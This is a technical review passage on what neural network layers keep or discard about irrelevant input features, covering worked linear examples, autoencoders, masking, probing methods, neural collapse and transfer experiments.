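### Why a wider layer may keep the nuisance

Suppose a network with two hidden units is trained only on the label. Its output is a weighted sum of the two units' activations. For now, we hold the weights in this sum, called the readout, fixed at (1, 0), so the output equals the first unit's activation. The initial weights on s are (1, 0), which are already correct, and those on n are (0.6, 0.8), so the two activations start as s + 0.6n and 0.8n.

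The weights on n are b₁ and b₂. If the loss is half the mean squared error, it equals 9b₁²/2, and its gradient is 9b₁ with respect to b₁ and zero with respect to b₂. With a step size of 0.01, each training step multiplies b₁ by 0.91, so b₁ falls from 0.6 to less than 0.0001 in 100 steps, while b₂ stays at 0.8. The trained network outputs s almost exactly, but dividing its second unit's value by 0.8 recovers n.

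Before training, n contributes a variance of 9 to the hidden layer. After training, it contributes 5.76 and s contributes 1, so about 85% of the layer's variance comes from n, which has no effect on the output. The drop in n's variance is the same kind of partial loss that Hermann and Lampinen found with probes.

A wider layer keeps a larger share of its nuisance weights under label training. With a fixed readout and one output, training removes only the part of those weights that points along the readout. In a layer of 1,000 units with random initial weights, this part averages a thousandth of their squared length. With ten outputs, it would be about a hundredth. The one-unit network had to remove n because its only unit fed the output.

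Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, shrinks the idle weight b₂. With a penalty of 0.005 times the squared weight, each step multiplies b₂ by 0.9999, so it takes about 7,000 steps to halve. The nuisance would eventually disappear, but far more slowly than the label loss removed it from the first unit.

The readout in a real network also trains, and this gives the network another way to deal with n. Suppose the hidden weights stay fixed and only the readout changes. A readout of (1, −0.75) gives s + 0.6n − 0.75 × 0.8n = s, so the second unit cancels the nuisance in the first. Three different networks now produce the same output:

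| Network | Weights on n | Readout | Hidden variance from n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the readout trains | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.75) | 9 |
| Only the hidden layer trains | (0, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 5.76 |
| Smallest possible weights | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every two-layer linear network that reaches the lowest possible error on a given task. They show that its first-layer weights always have the form

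W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ.

The first term handles the inputs relevant to the task. Pᵢ picks out irrelevant directions in which the inputs vary, such as n, and Pᵤ picks out directions in which the training inputs never vary. The matrix Γ₂ is arbitrary, and Γ₁ is constrained only in that the readout must be able to cancel any irrelevant input that overlaps with the relevant part. This forces the weights on n to be zero when there is a single hidden unit, but with two units they can take any values that are not proportional to the weights on s.

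This freedom disappears if the solution must have the smallest sum of squared weights, because that solution ignores irrelevant inputs. Braun and colleagues looked for practical reasons why a network might reach it. Robustness to noise in the weights is one such reason, since it rules out irrelevant inputs in the hidden layer. In the example, a random error of variance 0.01 in each readout weight adds 0.0576 to the mean squared error through the idle second unit, but only 0.01 through the first. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not require the network to ignore irrelevant inputs, and neither does good performance on new data, because in their model the hidden layer can hold irrelevant inputs without affecting test error.

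They also tested networks with ReLU units, for which no complete description of the solutions exists. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on the MNIST digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. In another test, they added units with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones, much like the second unit above. The test error didn't change, but when they added noise to the weights, it rose faster than in the original network. ReLU networks can therefore also encode irrelevant inputs, but because these tests changed the networks deliberately, they don't show how much irrelevant information networks encode after ordinary training.

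### Large and small initial weights

The initial weights largely determine which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) reviews two regimes of training. In the lazy regime, the hidden representations barely change from their random starting point. This typically happens in very wide networks or with large initial weights. In the rich regime, which usually requires small initial weights, the representations change substantially and come to reflect the task. The network in the table above that trains only its readout is an extreme case of lazy learning, and it keeps all of the nuisance.

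The scale of the initial weights also determines how much an idle unit matters. In the version with the fixed readout, suppose the weights on n start at (0.006, 0.008). Training leaves the 0.008 in place, and n then contributes a variance of about 0.0006 to the hidden layer, against 1 for the signal. If the weights start at (6, 8), n contributes 576. An exact probe could read the nuisance in both cases, but with the small initial weights, a little noise would hide it.

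The relative size of the two layers' weights also matters. The gradient for the hidden weights is proportional to the readout weights, and the gradient for the readout is proportional to the hidden activations, so the layer with the smaller weights tends to change more. Dominé and colleagues note that a network with small weights overall can still be lazy if one layer's weights are much larger than the other's. They derive exact formulas for how the representations develop, but only for inputs that vary equally in every direction, so the formulas do not cover the example here, in which n has nine times the variance of s.

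Nonlinear networks show a similar contrast. In the simulations of *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022), lazy networks passed the inputs to the hidden layer through effectively random projections, while rich networks gave relevant features priority over irrelevant ones. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022), a review, describes a context-dependent task in which networks decided whether to plant a tree. The right answer depended on the tree's leafiness in one garden and on its branch density in the other. The hidden layer of the lazy networks reproduced the full grid of leafiness and branch density. The rich networks learned much more slowly and compressed whichever feature was irrelevant in the current garden.

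Initial weights can also matter in autoencoders. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* studies networks whose encoder and decoder share the same weights, and finds that large initial weights can stop them from reaching the PCA solution. For example, suppose the data vary in only one direction, with variance 1, and a single unit has weight a on that direction and weight c on another in which they do not vary. The reconstruction error is (1 − a²)² + a²c². If c² is greater than 2, this error rises as a moves away from zero. Training that starts near a = 0 then ends with a code of zero for every input, even though a perfect solution exists at a = 1 and c = 0.

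### Pixel variance and object classes

Whether an autoencoder discards what a classifier needs depends on whether real data resemble the example, with the label in a direction of low variance. Balestriero and LeCun tested this on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They computed the principal components of the images and removed some of them from every image. Then they trained and tested a convolutional network on the filtered images. With only the top components, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, it reached 45% accuracy. With only the bottom components, which hold 20%, it reached 55%. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two groups overlap.)

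*From Pixels to Components* (Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the components with the most variance capture the image's colours and those with the least capture its edges. Pixel error depends mostly on the high-variance components, but the low-variance ones often contain more information about what the object is.

Still, "uninformative" in Balestriero and LeCun's title is too strong a word for the top components. Guessing among 200 classes gives 0.5% accuracy, so a network that reaches 45% has learned a great deal from them. The nuisance in the two-variable example, by contrast, has no information about the label. The two groups in the comparison also differ in both variance and size. Natural images concentrate most of their variance in relatively few components, so the bottom group contains many more components than the top group. An autoencoder with a short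 code can keep only a fixed number of directions, and the test does not show that the same number of bottom components would have been better for classification.

A second measure is closer to the autoencoder's choice. For each code length K, Balestriero and LeCun calculated how much of the label the first K principal components can linearly predict, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the two-variable example, the score would be 0 for one component and 1 for two. On TinyImageNet, it rose only in proportion to K, so predicting the label fully would take a code as long as the image. The score was also lower for CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, than for CIFAR-10, which has similar images in ten.

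Images without backgrounds are the exception. For these, the first components predicted the label well even when the code was only 20% as long as the input, and the bottom components lost their advantage in the filtering test. These images lack the large-variance nuisance in the example, so the direction that matters most for pixel error is also useful for the label. Tests on handwritten digits alone would therefore be misleading about how well reconstruction serves classification.

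*SEMASIA* (2026) reports a similar difference for nonlinear encoders. Codes from encoders trained to reconstruct pixels did not form the clear class clusters that appeared after training on labels. The codes for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which show digits and clothes on plain backgrounds, were partly grouped by class, probably because images of the same class look alike.

*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) compares ordinary regression with regression on components learned from separate, unlabelled data. When the label was only partly aligned with those components, the unlabelled data helped only if there were many unlabelled examples and few labelled ones. With few labels, the benefit of reducing the number of dimensions can outweigh the loss of some signal.

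### Directions with more variance come first

A code long enough for both s and n would avoid the conflict, but an autoencoder may still take a long time to learn s. Suppose each variable has its own unit, with encoder weight e and decoder weight d, and both units start with the same small weights. For a variable with variance v, the reconstruction loss is v(1 − ed)²/2. The gradients for both weights are proportional to v, so when the steps are small, the network learns n exactly nine times as fast as s. If training stopped early, the code would contain n and hardly any s.

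Balestriero and LeCun saw this order in nonlinear autoencoders, both convolutional and fully connected. They split the reconstruction error by principal component during training and found that it fell first in the top components and exponentially more slowly in the bottom ones. This is consistent with their proof that a network with a sufficiently powerful encoder behaves like the linear model at the start of training, and continues to do so if the decoder is linear.

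This may explain why some reconstruction methods need such long training. Balestriero and LeCun give the example of the masked autoencoder, which is trained to fill in the missing parts of an image. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the accuracy obtained from its representations was still improving after 1,600 passes through the data. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment tracked pixel error in each component, and the link to object classes relies on the filtering test.

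### Equal reconstruction, unequal codes

If the class depends on directions that contribute little to pixel error, that error cannot show whether a code contains the class. For example, if s had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, an autoencoder that dropped s would increase its error by only about 0.1% of the total variance, but its code would be useless for predicting the label.

Balestriero and LeCun built such pairs of networks with real images. They trained convolutional autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, some on reconstruction alone and others with a label loss added on the same code. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The error was the same on training and test images, and the gap in accuracy appeared with both linear and nonlinear probes. A good code for classification was therefore possible without increasing reconstruction error,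 but training on reconstruction alone did not produce it.

Ghandikota's later undergraduate thesis, *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, supervised by Balestriero, repeats the idea on a larger scale, with 586 masked autoencoders trained on the same ten classes. Linear-probe accuracy varied by 55 to 65 percentage points at nearly equal reconstruction error, and the rank correlation between error and accuracy was weak (−0.23 to 0.19).

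Most of that spread comes from the labels. The thesis added a label loss with weights from −1 to 1, where negative weights push the encoder away from the labels. Runs with positive weights generally reached about 73–75% accuracy, while runs with negative weights or none ended at around 10%, which is chance. The thesis therefore doesn't show that autoencoders trained without labels differ this much. Chance-level accuracy is also surprisingly low for a masked autoencoder, since Balestriero and LeCun's plain autoencoders reached about 50% on these classes. The label-free runs may have trained poorly.

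The thesis found that a label weight of 0.001 or less was enough to produce the jump in accuracy, but in the one-unit example the label loss needs eight times the weight of the reconstruction loss to bring s into the code. The masked autoencoders seem closer to the two-unit case, where the code has room for both s and n, and even a weak label loss can add s.

### Noise and masking

One can also change the reconstruction task instead of adding labels. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and has to output the clean original. Balestriero and LeCun also solved the linear version of this task and found that the effect depends on the type of corruption.

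Gaussian noise, a separate normally distributed error added to each pixel, does not change which directions a linear autoencoder keeps. If the noise has variance τ, encoding a direction of variance v reduces the loss by v²/(v + τ). In the two-variable example, the reduction is 1/(1 + τ) for s and 81/(9 + τ) for n. Both shrink as the noise grows, but the reduction for n is larger at every noise level because v²/(v + τ) increases with v. We can therefore rule out Gaussian noise as a remedy in the linear model without knowing the label.

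Masking, which deletes random parts of the input, can change the order. It doesn't in the example so far, because neither s nor n helps to predict the other. But suppose the same signal appears in five pixels, each with variance 1, while the nuisance still occupies one pixel with variance 9. Without masking, encoding the signal reduces the total error by 5 and encoding the nuisance reduces it by 9, so a one-unit autoencoder keeps the nuisance. If each pixel is hidden with probability 0.75 and the network is trained to restore all six, the reductions become 3.125 for the signal and 2.25 for the nuisance, so the best code keeps the signal instead. This happens because one visible copy of the signal helps to restore the other four, while no other pixel helps to restore a hidden nuisance pixel.

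Masking thus favours whatever is spread over many pixels, whether that is information about the label or a uniform background. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) derives the solution for a linear masked autoencoder and shows that the share of the image hidden and the size of the hidden patches set the spatial scale of the features it learns. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, masking improved the match between reconstruction and classification on CIFAR-100. On a set of handwritten Arabic digits, where the match was already good, every mask larger than a single pixel made it worse. The best patch size varied with the data set, and the benefit shrank as the code became longer. For nonlinear networks, they cite an increase in a masked autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy from about 50% without masking to 74% with it. *Joint‑Embedding vs Reconstruction* extends this kind of exact analysis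 to methods that make the representations of two views of an input agree.

Bizeul and colleagues built on these results by hiding principal components instead of patches of pixels. Their network sees a random subset of the components and has to predict the rest. Hiding patches can remove a small object completely, but hiding components cannot, because each component usually involves the whole image. They trained small vision transformers both ways and measured accuracy with a linear probe. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 41.7% when they hid the usual 75% of patches, 50.7% when they hid the best share of patches, and 59.0% when they hid the best share of components. On TinyImageNet, the corresponding figures were 11.5%, 15.5% and 22.5%.

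The two higher figures for each data set come from shares chosen for their classification accuracy, so they depend partly on labels. Randomly varying the shares avoids that choice, and components still did better than patches, with 44.0% against 41.9% on CIFAR-10 and 16.9% against 7.5% on TinyImageNet. The advantage was smaller when the whole encoder was then trained on labels. With the best shares, components reached 84.8% against 80.5% for patches on CIFAR-10, and 44.5% against 42.8% on TinyImageNet.

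## What can be read from layers trained on labels

We can work out from a linear network's weights what information its hidden layer keeps. This is rarely possible for a deep nonlinear network, so researchers rely on probes, which are small predictors trained on the outputs of a frozen layer.

### Information for a limited observer

A probe's success depends on what kind of predictor it is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built this dependence into a definition of information. First choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. For a property A of the input and a layer's activations T, let H_V(A | T) be the lowest average of −log₂ p that any predictor in V can reach, where p is the probability it gives to the true value of A. Let H_V(A) be the lowest average without access to T. The V-information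 is the difference:

I_V(T → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | T).

This is the readable information about A, in bits. The family V must include predictors that ignore the activations, so the value is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. For linear predictors with a squared loss, V-information is proportional to the share of variance that the best prediction explains, which is the score the previous section used for the network with one hidden unit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single examples, which is negative when the predictor would have done better on that example by ignoring the input.

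Readable information can increase from one layer to the next, although mutual information cannot. For example, the earlier code for coloured shapes stores c for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and m for whether shape and colour match (+1 for red circles and blue squares, −1 otherwise). The shape is the product cm, which is +1 for circles and −1 for squares. A linear probe on c and m can predict the shape no better than chance, so the layer holds 0 bits of linearly readable information about it. If the next layer has two ReLU units that compute max(0, c + m) and max(0, −c − m), their sum minus 1 equals cm, so a linear probe on that layer can read the full bit. The mutual information with the shape is 1 bit in both layers.

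The same two units reduce the readable information about colour from 1 bit to half a bit, as a by-product of how this layer computes the shape. Red circles give the activations (2, 0) and blue circles give (0, 2), but red and blue squares both give (0, 0). In other layers, the steps that make the label easier to read could also make irrelevant information easier to read.

### Ruling out other explanations of a high score

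A probe has its own parameters, so it may score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

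| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags but differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both tagging and memorising.

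Others have criticised the design of the control. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for such a task only memorises, so the task does not resemble natural language, and proposes a different baseline called a control function. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the dispute makes little practical difference. They show that the two methods have the same error apart from irrelevant terms and mostly agree on which probes to choose. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the tags with the help of the activations. This figure was stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy varied. Selectivity is still used,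 and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as the standard check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation.

A control task does not show whether training put the information in the layer, so the experimenter still needs the untrained baseline. Even with both checks, a probe for colour could succeed by using information about shape if colour and shape are correlated in the data. Ruling this out requires images in which they vary independently.

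### Shape, colour and texture before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen's experiment meets most of these conditions. It used linear probes, included untrained networks, and probed with images in which the properties were uncorrelated. It had no control task, but it used the same kind of probe on trained and untrained networks, so the probe's capacity is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

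One of its two image sets, Trifeature, contains the coloured and textured shapes described earlier. The networks learned seven of the ten shapes, colours or textures from 3,430 images, so chance accuracy is 14.3%. The validation images always had values of the other properties that did not appear in the training images. A network trained on colour, for example, might have to name the colour of a triangle without ever having seen one.

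The other set, Navon, consists of large letters made of small ones. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Each of the 26 large letters is made from each of the 25 other letters, in five positions, which gives 3,250 images. The networks learned 23 letters, so chance is 4.3%.

The researchers used two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. In untrained versions of both, colour was easiest to read with probes, then shape, then texture. Accuracy fell in untrained AlexNet's fully connected layers but stayed above chance. For the Navon letters, probes reached about 25% accuracy on untrained ResNet-50 and more than 60% on the last convolutional layer of untrained AlexNet, so the baseline depends heavily on the architecture.

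After training, the property used as the label was highly readable from every layer Hermann and Lampinen probed. Training partly suppressed the other properties, which became harder to read from one layer to the next. The earlier analysis of linear networks suggests that narrow layers may be one reason, because they leave less room for information that isn't needed to predict the label. AlexNet's two hidden fully connected layers normally have 4,096 units each, but the researchers reduced them in proportion to the number of classes, to 29 units for Trifeature. Width can't be the whole explanation, though, because irrelevant properties also became harder to read in ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer is much wider. Hermann and Lampinen leave the effect of width to future work.

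The researchers also compared networks without using probes. For each network, they measured how different the activations were for every pair of images, then correlated these differences between networks. Two networks trained on shape had a correlation of 0.62, about the same as two untrained ones, while two trained on texture had a correlation of 0.41. Networks trained on different properties resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network. Training on one label therefore changes much of the representation in ways specific to that label, though other properties remain partly readable.

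### When two properties predict the label

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly, so the network could use either one. For example, all triangles, and only triangles, might be red. After training, colour was almost perfectly readable in AlexNet, while shape was less readable than in the untrained network. When the two properties were shape and texture, shape was more readable. In both cases, the more readable property had also been easier to read before training. The same properties were more readable in ResNet-50.

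A network can therefore suppress a property even when it is relevant to the label. Shape is relevant under the simpler definition in the first section, because knowing it reveals the label, but not under the stricter one, because it adds no information about the label once the colour is known. The probe results fit the stricter definition better, but neither definition predicts which of the two properties the network will keep. That seems to depend on which one the network can extract easily at the start of training.

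Training also usually doesn't make a property easier to read when that property predicts the label only some of the time. The researchers varied how often a second property matched the one that determined the label, from 10% of images (no correlation) to 90%. The second property's readability usually stayed the same as in the untrained network or fell by an amount that hardly depended on the correlation. It rose slightly only at 90%.

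They then tested whether an easy property can displace a more reliable one. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. The easy property could be computed from a weighted sum of half the digits. The difficult one was whether two digits in the other half differed, which no weighted sum can compute. The difficult property matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy one matched it only 80% of the time, a five-layer network still relied mainly on the easy one.

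Probes could reliably read the difficult property only from networks that used it, and a nonlinear probe with more training data did little better than a linear one. However, probes could recover single digits from the irrelevant half with about 80% accuracy. These results are compatible because a probe that gets each of two digits right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets their comparison right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A network can therefore keep much of the information needed to compute a property even when the property itself is hard to recover.

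### Irrelevant properties that become easier to read

Other experiments seem to contradict this picture. In a 2016 study presented in Stanford University lecture slides, Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo trained a convolutional network to categorise objects and measured during training how well a simple readout could estimate each object's position. The estimates improved as training went on, even though a good categoriser should give the same answer wherever the object is. The test images showed objects at random positions, sizes and angles on unrelated photographic backgrounds. The top hidden layer gave the best readout for all the properties they tested. They also found that neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain encoded such properties more explicitly than neurons in earlier areas.

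*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) found a third pattern in networks trained on data from an online game. Players indicate the direction of a central bird and ignore the birds around it, called flankers. For each of 75 players, the paper trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the player's choices and response times. A linear probe could read the central bird's direction with only 27% accuracy from the first layer, where chance is 25%, but with at least 97% accuracy from the fourth. The flankers' direction and the arrangement of the birds also became easier to read in the middle layers, then harder again in the later ones. The group's position on the screen became easier to read up to the second-to-last layer and only slightly harder in the last.

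These properties affected how players responded, so they were not strictly irrelevant to the networks' targets. Jaffe and colleagues therefore also trained networks of the same design on only the correct answers. Information about the flankers again increased through the early and middle layers, and their direction remained highly readable in later layers. The arrangement of the birds was less readable than in the networks that imitated players.

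Depth explains some of the disagreement. Hermann and Lampinen probed only the upper layers of their networks, which is where the flankers' direction became harder to read in the bird game. The suppression they found and the later decline Jaffe and colleagues found could be the same effect. But depth does not account for Hong and colleagues' result, since position was most readable in their top hidden layer and became more readable with training.

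The images may matter because they determine how much a probe can read before training. Colour in the Trifeature images was already perfectly readable from an untrained network's last convolutional layer, so training could not make it more readable. An object's position on a cluttered photograph is much harder to find, so training has room to make it more readable. But training does not always help when a property starts out hard to read. Texture was the hardest property to read from the untrained networks, and training on shape or colour made it even harder.

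A better explanation is that some irrelevant properties depend on computations also needed to predict the label. To name an object on a cluttered background, a network may have to separate the two, which would also help to locate the object. In the bird game, a network that can detect which way a bird faces can do so for every bird in the picture. Jaffe and colleagues found evidence of this sharing in the middle layers, where the directions in activation space that encoded the central bird overlapped strongly with those that encoded the flankers. In later layers they overlapped less. Colour, by contrast, does not help a network to recognise a triangle.

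This explanation fits all three experiments, but none of them tested it directly. The experiments differ in images, architecture, task and choice of property. A direct test would keep the network and the labels fixed, change only the background, and check whether training makes position easier to read only on cluttered images.

### Differences within a class

The last hidden layer differs from earlier ones because the loss acts on it most directly, usually through a single linear step. In this layer, neural collapse shrinks each class to nearly a single point. Papyan and colleagues found in 2020 that this happens when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, and that the class averages also move towards equal distances from one another.

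Theories of neural collapse often treat each image's last-layer vector as a variable that training can set freely. Under that assumption, the best arrangement of the vectors depends only on the labels. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) points out that these theories ignore the images, so they can't show whether images with the same label stay distinguishable.

To test this, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until the usual measures showed collapse. Within each merged class, the representations still formed two clusters, one for each original class. The researchers found these clusters with an algorithm that didn't use the original labels, then trained a linear probe on the clusters to distinguish all ten classes. After they matched the clusters to the class names,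 the probe reached over 93% accuracy on test images, about as good as a network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

Classes can collapse almost to points in a layer while other features remain readable. Suppose the last layer places circles at +1 and squares at −1 on one axis, and red and blue at +0.01 and −0.01 on another. Colour contributes only a ten-thousandth as much variance as shape, so each class looks like a single point. But a linear probe can multiply the second axis by 100 and read the colour perfectly. The usual measure of collapse is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes the spread within classes, and Σ_B† is the pseudoinverse of the spread between class averages. It is zero in this example however far apart red and blue are, because it counts variation within a class only along directions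 in which the class averages differ.

Merging unrelated classes makes finer structure more likely to survive, because the network has to recognise both airplanes and dogs to give them the same label. When Yang and colleagues used the official groupings of CIFAR-100, which put similar things together, less of the finer structure survived. Crabs mixed with lobsters, and bicycles mixed with motorcycles, though both kinds of bike stayed apart from buses and trains. This fits the idea that two classes stay distinct when the network needs different features to recognise them. The clusters also depended on the architecture, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional design.

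### Better separation, worse transfer

A distinction that survives may still be too small to use. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses. For each loss, they measured how far apart the classes were in the last hidden layer, using 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. This index is 1 when every class is a single point. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer for eight other tasks. The table shows four of the losses and two of the tasks, recognising types of food and models of car.

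| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% |

The rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the new tasks was −0.93. Another experiment varied only one setting of the cosine loss, its temperature. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 barely changed ImageNet accuracy, but it increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77 and lowered accuracy on cars from 45.1% to 25.7%.

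Among the new tasks, slightly more separation helped only with pet breeds. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are ImageNet classes, so the network had already learned most of the distinctions the task required. Kornblith and colleagues describe strongly separated representations as overfitted to the training classes, though not to the training images.

The information about cars may still have been there despite these results. The linear classifiers had a penalty on large weights, which limits how much they can magnify tiny differences like the 0.01 in the example above. The choice of loss also changed only roughly the last third of the layers. When the researchers retrained each whole network on the new task, the one first trained with squared error reached 91.4% on cars, and the one first trained with standard cross-entropy reached 91.3%.

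Losing readable detail within classes may help on the original task. In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) used V-information to define a representation with nothing readable beyond the label, so that no predictor in V can tell apart two examples with the same label. They prove that if the input determines the label and the representation also keeps the label as readable as possible, any predictor in V that fits the training data best will also do as well as possible on new data. Across 562 networks, less readable detail within classes went with better generalisation. Mutual information had no such consistent link in the compression experiments described earlier. However, the benefit applies to the label chosen in advance, and Kornblith and colleagues' results show that performance on other labels can suffer.

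The remaining detail can also be unwelcome, like the information about race in Song and Shmatikov's gender classifier. They call this overlearning, but only a comparison with an untrained network could show whether training created the information or failed to remove it. The privacy risk is the same either way, because anyone who receives the activations can use the information.

### Properties that never vary in training

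A network trained only on X-rays never has to distinguish an X-ray from a photograph of a street. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) argues that such networks discard all information about the type of image, which it calls the domain. This would explain why some medical classifiers fail to detect that an input isn't a medical image.

They prove that the representation contains zero information about the domain, but they assume the information bottleneck's penalty on every bit of information about the input, which ordinary training lacks. In Braun and colleagues' analysis of linear networks, the loss does not constrain the weights along directions in which the training inputs never vary. The domain is such a direction, so training on the label alone favors neither keeping nor removing it.

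The experiments measured how often different detectors wrongly accept foreign images when their thresholds are set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For a ResNet-50 trained on images of colon tissue, a detector based on the network's confidence in its top answer accepted 53.0% of foreign images, averaged over eight other image sets. A detector based on the distance between the same network's internal activations and those of the training classes accepted only 12.5%. For kidney tissue, the rates were 76.6% and 3.8%. Much of the information about the domain was therefore still in the network, but the confidence score did not use it.

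The paper acknowledges that it did not show that any representation lacks information about the domain. Good detection proves that a representation contains at least some of this information, but a representation may contain a lot even when detection is poor.

A comparison in the same paper gives better evidence that training reduces what can be read from a network. The researchers tested DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a wide range of images, both frozen and after further training on the labels of a narrow data set. In both cases they detected foreign images by the distance between their representations and those of the nearest training examples. Averaged over ten data sets, the frozen model wrongly accepted 0.9% of images from other domains, and the retrained model 25.4%. The retrained model did better on images from the same domain but from classes missing in training,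 wrongly accepting 61.9%, compared with 79.7% for the frozen model.

This experiment has the same structure as Hermann and Lampinen's, but with a pretrained transformer instead of an untrained convolutional network. Training on labels made distinctions related to the classes easier to read and made information about the domain harder to read, but did not remove that information. To work around this, the researchers kept both models. The frozen one first rejects images from other domains, and the retrained one then checks the rest for unfamiliar classes. With DINOv2 in both roles, this reduced the share of images from other domains that were wrongly accepted to 3.2%, while the share for unfamiliar classes rose only from 61.9% to 65.2%.

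## What autoencoders keep and lose

Classifiers partly keep colour even when they don't need it, so one might expect an autoencoder, which has to reproduce colour, to keep everything. Cheung, Bansal and colleagues (2014) reason in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* that if the decoder can fully reconstruct the input, the code must preserve every factor of variation. Shen, Li and colleagues (2016) likewise describe autoencoders in *Training Auto-encoders Effectively via Eliminating Task-irrelevant Input Variables* as trying to capture everything in the input, including what is irrelevant to the task.

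The first argument is valid, but it requires perfect reconstruction, which autoencoders rarely achieve. What they lose depends on the length of the code, how the loss measures errors, and whether training adds noise or penalties.

### A small object on a large background

Suppose an image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. The background is either dark (brightness 0.4) or light (0.6), and a white square of 2 × 2 pixels (brightness 1) appears at a fixed place on the left or right. The four combinations are equally likely. The label is the side the square is on, and the autoencoder's code holds a single bit.

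If the bit records the background, the decoder has no information about where the square is. Under squared error, its best output at each of the eight pixels the square might cover is halfway between white and the background. The error is 0.3 on dark images and 0.2 on light ones, so the average squared error is 0.065 per pixel and 0.52 in total. If the bit records the side instead, the square is correct, but the decoder's best output for the other 1,020 pixels is 0.5. Each adds a squared error of 0.01, for a total of 10.2.

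The best one-bit code therefore records the background and contains no information about the label. This is true of any encoder and decoder, however deep. The background code removes 95% of the error of 10.7 that an empty code would leave. A code for the side the square is on would give a lower error only if the square covered at least 74 pixels, or 7% of the image.

The decoder's output in this example shows a faint square in both places. *Variance Loss in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) reports a related effect across many architectures and data sets, in which reconstructions vary less than the originals by an amount close to the mean squared error. This happens because a decoder that lacks some detail outputs the mean of the possibilities, and the variance lost by averaging equals the remaining squared error.

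A two-bit code could store both the background and the side, but a longer code doesn't always help. In *Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss*, Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki (2020) trained autoencoders on 64 × 64 images from a game in which a small spacecraft lands on the moon. They then trained small networks to predict the lander's position from the code. The average error was between 13.2 and 13.5 pixels for every code length from 32 to 256 units, so lack of space in the code was probably not the main problem.

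They also trained autoencoders with a perceptual loss, which compares a second network's activations on the original and on the copy. Pixel error can favour a worse copy. For example, if a copy shifts one-pixel black and white stripes by one pixel, every pixel is wrong, and a plain grey image scores better. With the perceptual loss, the position error fell to 1.4 pixels. The second network was an early part of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet labels, so the improvement came partly from labels.

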